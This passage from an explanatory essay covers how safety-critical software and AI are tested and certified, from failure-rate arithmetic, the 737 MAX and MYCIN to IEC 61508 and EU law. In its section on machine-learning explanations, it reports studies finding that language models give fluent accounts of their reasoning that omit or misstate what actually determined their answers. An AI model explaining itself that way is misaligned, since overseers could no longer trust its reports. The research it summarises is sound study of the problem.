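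The accident exposes a weakness in the 3/*p* rule. A thousand eight-hour tests of the system without a failure would add up to 8,000 hours and seem to show a rate below one failure in about 2,700 hours. Yet once it had run for 100 hours, the system would fail almost every time someone needed it, because its failure rate was not constant. Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that if the rate changes during a mission, engineers have to test at every stage of it, which takes even longer.

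### The Boeing 737 MAX

Testers could have found the Patriot's error by comparing its clock with an accurate one. The software at the centre of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes would have passed a similar check, because it largely met its specification.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made it handle differently at steep angles. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

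Boeing made its mistake before the programming, when it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion target did not apply. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the false sensor reading and the many alarms that came with it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a change.

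Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This claim can be true only if "failure" means a departure from the specification. That definition excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and would exclude most of the accidents that Leveson blames on flawed requirements. A numerical target has the same limitation, because engineers apply it only to the failures they have recognised as catastrophic.

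### What carries over to AI

The arithmetic of testing applies equally to AI because it depends only on whether a program fails, not on whether people wrote its rules or a computer fitted its parameters. A trained model needs the same 340,000 years of testing to show that it meets the aviation target.

By Lohn's 2020 figures, the best image classifiers of the time fell far short of such rates. A program that examines ten images a second would have to get 99.999997 percent of them right to fail less than once in a thousand hours, aviation's least demanding level. This calculation counts every wrong answer as a system failure, which is too pessimistic for a car that sees the same pedestrian in many successive images.

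For frontier AI, the bigger difficulty is choosing the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is specific to the setting it is used in, and that nobody knows how to convert a result for one setting into a result for another. A flight-control program has one setting, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything and sometimes try hard to make it misbehave, so testers face a problem similar to the one Parnas described. Frequent updates make this worse because test results for one version may not hold for the next.

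One advantage of AI might be that its performance changes gradually as inputs change. In conventional software, a tiny change in the input can cause a completely different result, so a good result on one input is little evidence of how the software will handle similar inputs. Lohn found that the accuracy of image classifiers fell gradually as pictures became less like the training data. But individual answers can still change suddenly even if average accuracy changes gradually. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

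Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI statistically. A public authority would first set a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. For an automatic braking system, these might be 10⁻⁹ failures per hour under glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The developer would then take images the system classifies correctly, apply many random disturbances to each, and record the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these values follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the developer can use their spread to estimate how likely a disturbance is to cause a mistake. Averaging these estimates over many images gives a figure for the whole system, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far that average is likely to be from the true value.

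The proposal has two merits: the authority would have to state publicly how much risk it accepts, and an outsider could repeat the test without seeing the model's parameters. But the method seems unable to reach the rate in Levy and Perl's own example. They note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. The standard formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate an average to within 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years.

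The bell curve doesn't solve this, because developers could check its shape only where they had data and would have to assume that it held for events too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation. Levy and Perl report that on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1 percent of the exact values. If that means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times larger than the target. The method also starts from images that the system already classifies correctly, so it leaves out the ones it gets wrong without any disturbance. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range. The braking system is an illustration, not a certified product. The method looks better suited to modest targets, such as one failure in a thousand disturbed images.

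### Confidence in a safety case

Frontier developers have shown more interest in safety cases than in failure rates. A safety case can draw on many kinds of evidence, but somebody still has to judge how far to believe it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on this. They took part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to give criminals meaningful help with cyberattacks. The part had seven components, and all of them had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, each component needed

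*0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993*

or 99.3 percent confidence. If each component had 95 percent, the conclusion would have only about 70 percent. A full safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach such confidence, especially in claims about the future. Separate lines of argument for the same conclusion could help, although these would have to be independent of each other, as with programs that vote.

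This 95 percent measures confidence in a claim about the failure rate, not the failure rate itself. Barrett and colleagues compare it to how often a forecaster's predictions of sunshine come true, as distinct from the prediction itself. A developer could be 95 percent confident that a system causes serious harm less than once in a million years, but the remaining 5 percent of doubt might matter far more than the one in a million. They add that DO-178C and the carmakers' standard define how much checking a given risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI.

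### Borrowing a number from nuclear power

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want countries to set a limit on the risk of accidental launch for AI in nuclear command and control. Like the Nuclear Threat Initiative, they think a promise of human control is not enough. They follow the model of civil nuclear regulation, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had by 1986 adopted a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one accidental nuclear launch in ten million years, whatever technology a country uses.

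Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. If an AI reports a threat that doesn't exist, for example, a second system might correct the data, or an officer might check the original sensor readings. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives the chance that the error leads to a launch. The earlier calculation for false alarms is a simpler version of this method. With its illustrative values for a country that launches on warning, the proposed limit would allow one false alarm in 50,000 years.

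Experience could never confirm such a figure. Nuclear-armed countries have gone about 80 years without an accidental launch, which by the 3/*p* rule supports only the claim that the risk is below about 4 percent a year. The reactor benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a hundred reactors that ran for 50 years without a large release would support only a rate below one in 1,700 per reactor-year. The figure and the benchmark both have to come from models, which are weakest where one cause can defeat several safeguards at once.

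Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. An event tree can also be useful without a credible overall risk estimate, since analysts building one have to list the safeguards and ask whether any of them share a weakness.

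### Whether anyone has adopted a target

No frontier developer or regulator appears to have adopted a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm from AI. Levy and Perl reviewed the European Union's AI Act, the main US framework and China's rules, among others, and found no measurable definition of acceptable risk in any of them. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, developers set their own criteria for accepting risk, which may include estimates of probability but don't have to.

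Some documents set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm, which are easy to mistake for failure-rate targets but don't limit how likely the harm may be. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

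The 2025 risk framework from Elon Musk's company xAI did set a rate, requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. This target covers behaviour on test questions, and turning it into a probability of severe harm would require knowing who asks, how often, and what they could do with an answer. The limit also gives much less protection if people can keep trying. If each attempt on a model right at the limit had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, someone who tried 60 phrasings of a restricted question would have about a 95 percent chance of getting an answer.

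## Expert systems: how rule-based AI was tested and explained

Engineers can measure how often a program fails without knowing how it reaches its answers. The builders of early expert systems thought users would also want the reasons behind each answer, since a doctor is unlikely to follow advice that a computer cannot explain. The best-known of these systems is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections.

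### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

An expert system's written rules make up its knowledge base, and the program that applies them is the inference engine. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the term "knowledge engineering" for turning an expert's knowledge into a knowledge base. MYCIN had several hundred rules. Most linked conditions to a conclusion, with a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) for the strength of the evidence.

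Here is a chain of three rules in MYCIN's style, with illustrative numbers. The patient may have meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

- Rule 1: if the spinal fluid contains little sugar and many white cells, the meningitis is bacterial (0.8).
- Rule 2: if the meningitis is bacterial and the patient has purple spots on the skin, the cause is meningococcus (0.7).
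- Rule 3: if the meningitis is bacterial and the patient lives in crowded barracks, the cause is meningococcus (0.4).

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To decide whether meningococcus was the cause, the inference engine would find rules 2 and 3. Both depend on whether the meningitis is bacterial, so it would turn to rule 1 and ask the doctor about the spinal fluid. Suppose the doctor is certain about the sugar, the spots and the barracks, but enters 0.9 for the white cells. The engine takes the least certain condition of each rule and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

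*bacterial meningitis: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72*

*meningococcus, from the spots: 0.72 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50*

*meningococcus, from the barracks: 0.72 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29*

When two rules support the same conclusion, the second closes part of the gap that the first left below 1:

*0.50 + 0.29 × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.65*

MYCIN would then look for drugs that work on the likely organisms and check them against the patient's allergies and other conditions. Here it would probably choose penicillin.

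The result of 0.65 is not a probability, because nobody has counted how many such patients have meningococcus. The last step also treats the spots and the barracks as separate evidence, although both rules rely on the same judgement that the meningitis is bacterial. This makes the conclusion look somewhat more certain than it should, much as agreement between two warning sensors does if one fault can affect both.

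### The blinded test of 1979

The MYCIN team first had specialists judge the program's advice on blood infections, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with one another about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a better-designed test on meningitis.

A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers ran MYCIN, unmodified, on written summaries of the cases. They gave the same summaries to five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a more junior specialist (a "fellow"), a resident and a medical student. All eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had received were the tenth set of prescriptions.

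Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it either equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
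|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, but the best of them was only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues reported shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues concluded only that MYCIN compared favourably with the specialists.

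The judges rejected about a third of MYCIN's advice and an even larger share of the specialists' advice. In the three cases where MYCIN's advice did not satisfy most of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of the judges wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. The doctors who treated the patients had also missed nothing treatable, but they had often prescribed several broad drugs where one or none would have been enough.

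Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the study's main weakness. A program that missed a treatable organism in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6 percent chance of missing none in ten. The test also left out a hard part of the job, because MYCIN worked from summaries of what doctors had already found when they examined the patients. Still, outsiders judged its advice blind alongside that of human experts. This was a demanding test for any medical software of the time, and AECL did nothing comparable for the Therac-25.

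### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible for its advice. Practical obstacles were probably at least as important. A doctor had to sit at a terminal connected to a large research computer and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them already answered in the hospital's paper records. A consultation could easily take half an hour. MYCIN also covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor needed a good idea of the problem before consulting it. Its builders were trying to answer questions about AI as well as medicine, and their research did not depend on whether any hospital adopted the program.

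Neither poor performance nor regulation seems to have been the reason. No rule required the 1979 evaluation, so the researchers applied a higher standard than any stated standard they had to meet.

### The FDA's exemption for competent humans

In February 1987, the FDA asked AECL to recommend taking the Therac-25 out of routine use. That September, the FDA published a draft policy on medical software. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), the draft exempted four kinds of software from registration and pre-market notification: general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and programs that gave a competent human the opportunity to intervene.

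A second draft in 1989 detailed the last exemption. Software that was not part of an already classified device would be exempt from active oversight if its makers "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". A commercial version of MYCIN would probably have qualified, because a doctor had to read its advice and write the prescription. The Therac-25's software would not have qualified, because it was part of a classified device and controlled the beam directly. Watson and colleagues, who worked for companies that the FDA regulates, write that the 1989 draft was the agency's working policy for almost 20 years.

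The exemption required less proof from manufacturers, on the assumption that a doctor would notice a bad answer. The FDA came to doubt this. Its *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) said that software was becoming so complex that it was increasingly difficult to decide when practitioners understood it well enough to recognise significant errors. The notice also reported that some manufacturers had sold accessories to classified devices without notifying the agency, probably because they had misunderstood the draft.

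A later American law keeps a similar exemption for some software if clinicians can review the basis of its advice themselves, but *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports the concern that inscrutable algorithms are eroding it. A doctor can compare a recommendation with her own opinion, but she might find a mistake in it if she can also see the reasons.

### Checking the rules themselves

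The nuclear industry took a more detailed approach. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, published NUREG/CR-6316, a set of reports on how to verify and validate expert systems. According to the user's manual, *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995), the user first decides how strict the checking has to be, then identifies the stage of development and the part of the system to test next. These choices lead to one of 16 packages of methods. The Commission intended the guidelines for conventional software and all kinds of AI, so the strictness depends on how complex the system is and how reliable it needs to be, regardless of how it was built.

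An expert system needs some extra checks because most of its behaviour comes from the knowledge base, where rules can combine badly. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* sorts the resulting faults into types, including the four in this table. The examples are illustrative.

| Fault | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One rule recommends a drug for infants, and another forbids it for patients with kidney disease | Conflicting advice for an infant with kidney disease |
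| Redundancy | One rule infers a bacterial infection from low sugar, and another infers it from low sugar and fever | The same evidence counts twice |
| Missing rule | No rule mentions recent brain surgery | Advice that ignores the surgery |
| Circularity | Rule A needs the conclusion of rule B, and rule B needs the conclusion of rule A | The program runs in a loop |

Redundant rules can inflate the result in a system that adds up evidence, though they are harmless in ordinary logic. If both rules in the example have a factor of 0.8, the combined factor for a patient with low sugar and fever is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96, even though the two findings may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

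A computer can find many of these faults by comparing the rules with one another. In 1982 researchers at Stanford wrote what is probably the first program to do so, for ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment. Such a checker is easy to use because it needs no medical knowledge, but it will miss an expert's false rule if no other rule conflicts with it.

Plant and Gamble found that many early standards suited conventional programs and focused more on adequate documentation than on whether an expert system's knowledge was complete and correct. Science Applications International Corp., the contractor that wrote NUREG/CR-6316, ran an experiment to test whether its own methods helped people find problems in a knowledge base. It described this experiment as the first known evaluation of its kind for any verification or validation activity.

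### Two expert systems for nuclear emergencies

One expert system, used at the Kuosheng nuclear power plant in Taiwan, helped reactor operators select and follow the right emergency procedure. Another, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's emergency operations centre, showed the safety team whether a damaged plant was still performing its critical safety functions, such as keeping the reactor cool. Both systems advised trained people and did not control the reactor.

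In *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller used the emergency centre's system and an early generic version of the Taiwanese one to try out a method for choosing final tests. They write that the version installed at Kuosheng had been adapted to the plant, verified and validated, but they do not describe the tests it had to pass.

Mirsky and colleagues' method relies on validation scenarios, which are realistic and difficult situations that a complete system has to handle after all other testing is over. They surveyed 39 validations of nuclear software and found no standard, regulation or guideline on how many scenarios to use or what type. The number of scenarios ranged from 2 to more than 3,800, and most developers used between 10 and 70. They recommended using measurements from real plants first, because these come closest to the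 conditions the software will run in.

For the Taiwanese system, they chose 16 scenarios. Six came from real events or tests at American plants, such as a partial failure to shut down a reactor at Browns Ferry, and ten from accidents that regulators require plants to analyse. For the emergency centre's system they chose 26, a number they described as arbitrary. A system would pass if its results agreed reasonably closely with the plant data or other reference, or if someone could explain any larger differences.

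Sixteen scenarios are too few to prove much by themselves. A system that gave bad advice in one emergency out of ten would have about a 19 percent chance of passing 16 randomly chosen scenarios and a 6 percent chance of passing 26. One failure in ten uses is the upper limit for SIL 1, the weakest level in IEC 61508. Mirsky and colleagues did not claim to show such a rate. They wanted a practical demonstration on hard cases to add to the earlier checks of the code and the rules.

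Mirsky and colleagues also let the developer choose the scenarios, reasoning that someone else had already done the main testing. The U.S. Air Force would not accept this for the most critical nuclear weapon software, whose checkers must keep their tests secret from the developer. Mirsky and colleagues treated AI and conventional software alike at this stage, since a scenario tests what a system does regardless of how it was built.

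### What a rule trace can show

When MYCIN prompted a doctor for a fact, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule that required it. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see a list of the rules that had led to it, called a rule trace. In the example above, the trace would list the three rules with their certainty factors.

A rule trace accurately records how the program reached its conclusion, but it does not show that the rules are right. An expert's bad guess at a certainty factor looks the same in the trace as a good one. A missing rule leaves no sign, so a doctor could find every step convincing and never notice that the system had ignored the patient's recent surgery.

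The rules also often left out the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, discovered this when he tried to use its rules to teach students. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A doctor who didn't know it could not tell from the trace when an exception might be justified.

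For some rules, the builders recorded an author, a justification and a reference to the medical literature. One such rule used the patient's race, along with other facts, as evidence about which fungus was causing an infection, and cited a 1976 article. A doctor who thought race was a poor guide could find the rule, read the article and object. Being able to challenge individual rules in this way is probably the greatest advantage of writing them down.

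Users get this advantage only if the builders let them see the rules. *The wizard behind the curtain* argues that expert systems are generally opaque to their users, unlike a book, whose contents are open to the reader. That seems too strong for MYCIN, but a company could easily sell a rule-based program that shows only its conclusions.

Mirsky and colleagues suggested a way to use traces for testing. A separate program would follow a path through the rules and describe each step in words, for example by stating the reactor's condition and the action a rule recommends. An engineer would then flag any step that looked wrong. The program could also insert changes to check whether a rule needed another condition. Having an expert judge the rules would address the main weakness of a trace, and the method would not require a working plant or simulator. But Mirsky and colleagues had neither fully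 designed nor tested it.

### Explanations from machine learning

An engineer can easily produce an exact trace of the simplest machine-learning programs, for example by printing the three terms of the braking formula given earlier. The same printout for a large neural network would contain billions of numbers.

Researchers have therefore tried to find larger patterns among the numbers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model and traced which internal features contributed to an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add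 the numbers but not the one it had used.

These traces are much less complete than MYCIN's. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the trace described an approximation of the model, which can differ from the model itself.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a rule trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how far readers can rely on this reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date. But the study shows that a model can give a fluent explanation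 that leaves out what determined its answer, which MYCIN's traces could not do.

A regulator could also choose not to require explanations. The certification method that Levy and Perl proposed in 2026 uses only a model's outputs, as the blinded test of MYCIN did. In 1979, the eight judges saw the doctors' and the computer's prescriptions without any reasons for them.

### How much explanation to ask for

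John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that people demand too much transparency from AI, since human decision-makers are not very transparent either. People often cannot say what influenced their decisions, and may sincerely give reasons that played no part in them. When a doctor explains a prescription, patients expect to hear about symptoms, risks and aims, not her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give the same kind of explanation, and suspect that demands to expose a system's inner workings come from an exaggerated idea of how well people can explain themselves.

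Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and they applied their argument to automated transport. They call this a double standard, but it is a justified one if the differences they rely on are relevant.

Some of the differences are probably relevant. A program with a systematic fault can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor with a mistaken belief harms only her own patients, and colleagues may correct her. Engineers can also examine and change a program's inner workings in ways that nobody can or should do with a doctor's brain, so an account of those workings has a practical use that an account of a doctor's brain would not.

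Zerilli and colleagues could rightly answer that a patient has no use for such an account. A doctor deciding whether to accept one prescription needs medical reasons she can compare with what she knows. But the results from 2025 are a problem for their position, because they show that a model can give plausible reasons that have little to do with its answer. People do this too, but a doctor has also passed examinations, worked under supervision and built up a record that others can judge.

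Investigators and certifiers need an account of a system's inner workings. After the Tyler accidents, Fritz Hager needed to know how the Therac-25 handled a quick correction, and sensible medical reasons for the prescribed dose would have been useless to him. It would have been reasonable to demand an explanation of the machine's workings from AECL, even though no hospital could demand the equivalent from a radiologist.

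## Rules that treat AI differently from other software

Some written rules treat AI differently from other software that does the same job. The best-known example is one line in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, which several writers have overinterpreted.

### The entry in IEC 61508

Part 3 of the standard grades techniques for designing safety software at each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that the entry "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" is graded "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it.

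In fault correction, the AI would only respond to faults in the control system, for example by estimating the reading of a broken sensor. Braband and Schäbe point out that an AI which does the controlling itself is not reacting to a fault, so the entry does not apply to it. The next entry in the list discourages systems that rearrange themselves after a fault, also from SIL 2 upwards. Both entries probably exist because a system that repairs itself in ways nobody planned is hard to predict.

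Even for fault correction, "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under the standard's key, developers who use such a technique should justify it in their safety plan and get the assessor's agreement.

The entry does not seem intended for trained networks either. Part 7 of the standard describes the technique favourably, on the grounds that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". That describes an expert system, not a neural network, because nobody derives a network's parameters from a specification.

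*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) says that IEC 61508 "practically" forbids AI in much critical infrastructure, and that the standards for railways, process plants and machinery are just as rigid. It also says that DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, bans AI at its higher levels, while ISO 26262, the car standard, allows AI because it never mentions AI. But DO-178C doesn't mention AI either, so by the same reasoning it would allow it.

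Sovrano and Masetti describe the effect of these standards more accurately than their wording. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the safety measures in IEC 61508 belong to the steps of conventional programming, such as designing modules and reviewing code. Developers who train a network follow different steps, so they can hardly show that they comply. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear software manual creates a similar obstacle without mentioning AI. But some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

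### A failure rate for the network alone

A system's SIL does not depend on whether it uses AI. Braband and Schäbe treat the control system as a black box, and analysts set the level by working out what would happen if it failed. An AI that replaces a conventional program therefore has the same SIL.

As evidence for software, IEC 61508 requires prescribed development work rather than a failure rate, but Braband and Schäbe would require a failure rate for a trained model. They propose giving the model part of the system's allowance for random failures. For example, if a function may fail dangerously once in a million hours and the hardware uses 60 percent of that allowance, the model may cause at most one dangerous failure in 2.5 million hours.

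This proposal treats the model's mistakes as random, although a fixed network makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. It is still reasonable if the inputs arrive unpredictably and resemble the data that engineers used to measure the error rate. Braband and Schäbe therefore want proof that the training data are representative, and want the developer to disclose the model to the assessor. They also argue that a single misclassified training example may represent a whole region of similar inputs, so the developer should either classify all the training data correctly or be able to calculate the error probability accurately.

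Their approach would require more of AI than of conventional software, because AI developers would have to produce a number that conventional developers never have to produce. Conventional developers can instead give an assessor readable code, which the assessor can't get from a neural network.

### The documents that follow

The 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It does not forbid AI in safety functions, and it sorts AI technology by how well existing safety methods fit it.

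| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and check the AI under existing safety standards |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can state which properties the AI needs and find methods to achieve them |
| III | Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods |

A model whose behaviour follows a well-understood physical relationship might belong to class I. A network that recognises people in pictures fits class II at best. For such systems, the report suggests separate criteria for collecting the data, building the model and producing its outputs. The class then has to be combined with the AI's role, because a program that can stop a machine by itself carries more risk than one that suggests a maintenance date.

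ISO and IEC also warn against models that keep learning in use, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

A technical report contains only advice, but a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to contain requirements. Its first part will cover the same three uses of AI and work together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The project was still unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period closed for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples.

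The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. In the draft published by the British standards body, BSI, as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the standard applies on its own to class I software, but applies to class II software only together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The draft explicitly requires more of some AI, but it also gives developers a route to compliance that the 2010 edition lacks. It is unclear how the standard applies to class III. The draft of Part 1 mentions this class only in connection with the hardware that runs it, whereas BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3* includes it in the scope of the software rules, in a sentence that seems to be missing some words.

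Sovrano and Masetti expected the EU to adopt or replace IEC 61508 by 2024 and probably to open it to AI, but voting on Part 1 is only due to close on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

Carmakers already have their own document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), developers must finish the safety analysis of the whole vehicle function before they start on the AI, then set requirements for the training data and monitor the AI's performance throughout its life. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how to turn a safety requirement for the vehicle, such as avoiding pedestrians, into a target for the AI.

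Aviation regulators are moving in a similar direction but started with modest uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and requires developers to freeze the model before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning, and the agency plans to deal with the finished kind first. Both regulators want extra evidence about training data and how well a model handles new inputs. Neither has lowered the safety target for aircraft functions that AI performs.

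### What the EU counts as AI

A rule that places extra requirements on AI has to define it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to the Act's introduction, this definition covers machine learning and systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but not systems that only carry out operations under rules defined solely by people.

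MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics, would probably count as AI under the EU's AI Act because its inference engine drew conclusions from a knowledge base. The Therac-25's software would not, because it followed explicit instructions. EU medical device law would cover both, but only MYCIN, which never entered routine care, would also fall under the AI Act.

Nolte and colleagues call the definition extremely broad and partly blurry, and argue that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could be said to infer something. The exclusion in the introduction answers part of this criticism but does not settle every case. People wrote all of MYCIN's rules too, but the program was distinctive in how it combined them.

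Other definitions of AI differ. ISO/PAS 8800 requires that an AI model produce its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues think this includes expert systems that reason logically from a knowledge base, though a developer could object that experts supplied all of that knowledge. Adler and Klaes would not call an expert system AI if people can interpret it. The same program could be AI under one document and ordinary software under another, even though its risk is the same.

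The EU AI Act requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act does not impose these requirements on conventional software that does the same job, such as closing a gas valve. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to an AI system in a missile warning centre.

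Most of this difference has not yet taken effect. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Machinery and liability

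The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers of many other safety components, such as conventional devices that detect people, may certify their own products if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Makers of self-evolving components do not have this option, even if they follow such standards.

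The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network that its maker trained once and then froze, because the network's behaviour evolved during training but no longer does.

Product liability law treats AI and other software almost alike. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts all software, including trained models, as a product. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person injured by a defective program does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the claimant only has to show that the point in question is likely. The court must then presume it, though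 the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

Courts must consider whether a product can keep learning after its sale, which matters more for AI than for other software. The presumption will also probably help people injured by opaque models more often than people injured by readable programs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### One machine guard, built twice

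Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to stop whenever a person comes within two metres. The engineers follow the order of measures that Adler and Klaes take from the machinery standards. They first try to remove the hazard, for example by limiting the arm's force, then add protective devices, and use warning signs only for any remaining risk. A weaker arm would be too slow for this factory, so they need a protective device. Suppose the risk analysis assigns that device SIL 2.

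In the conventional version, a laser scanner measures distances and a hand-written program stops the arm if any reading is below two metres.

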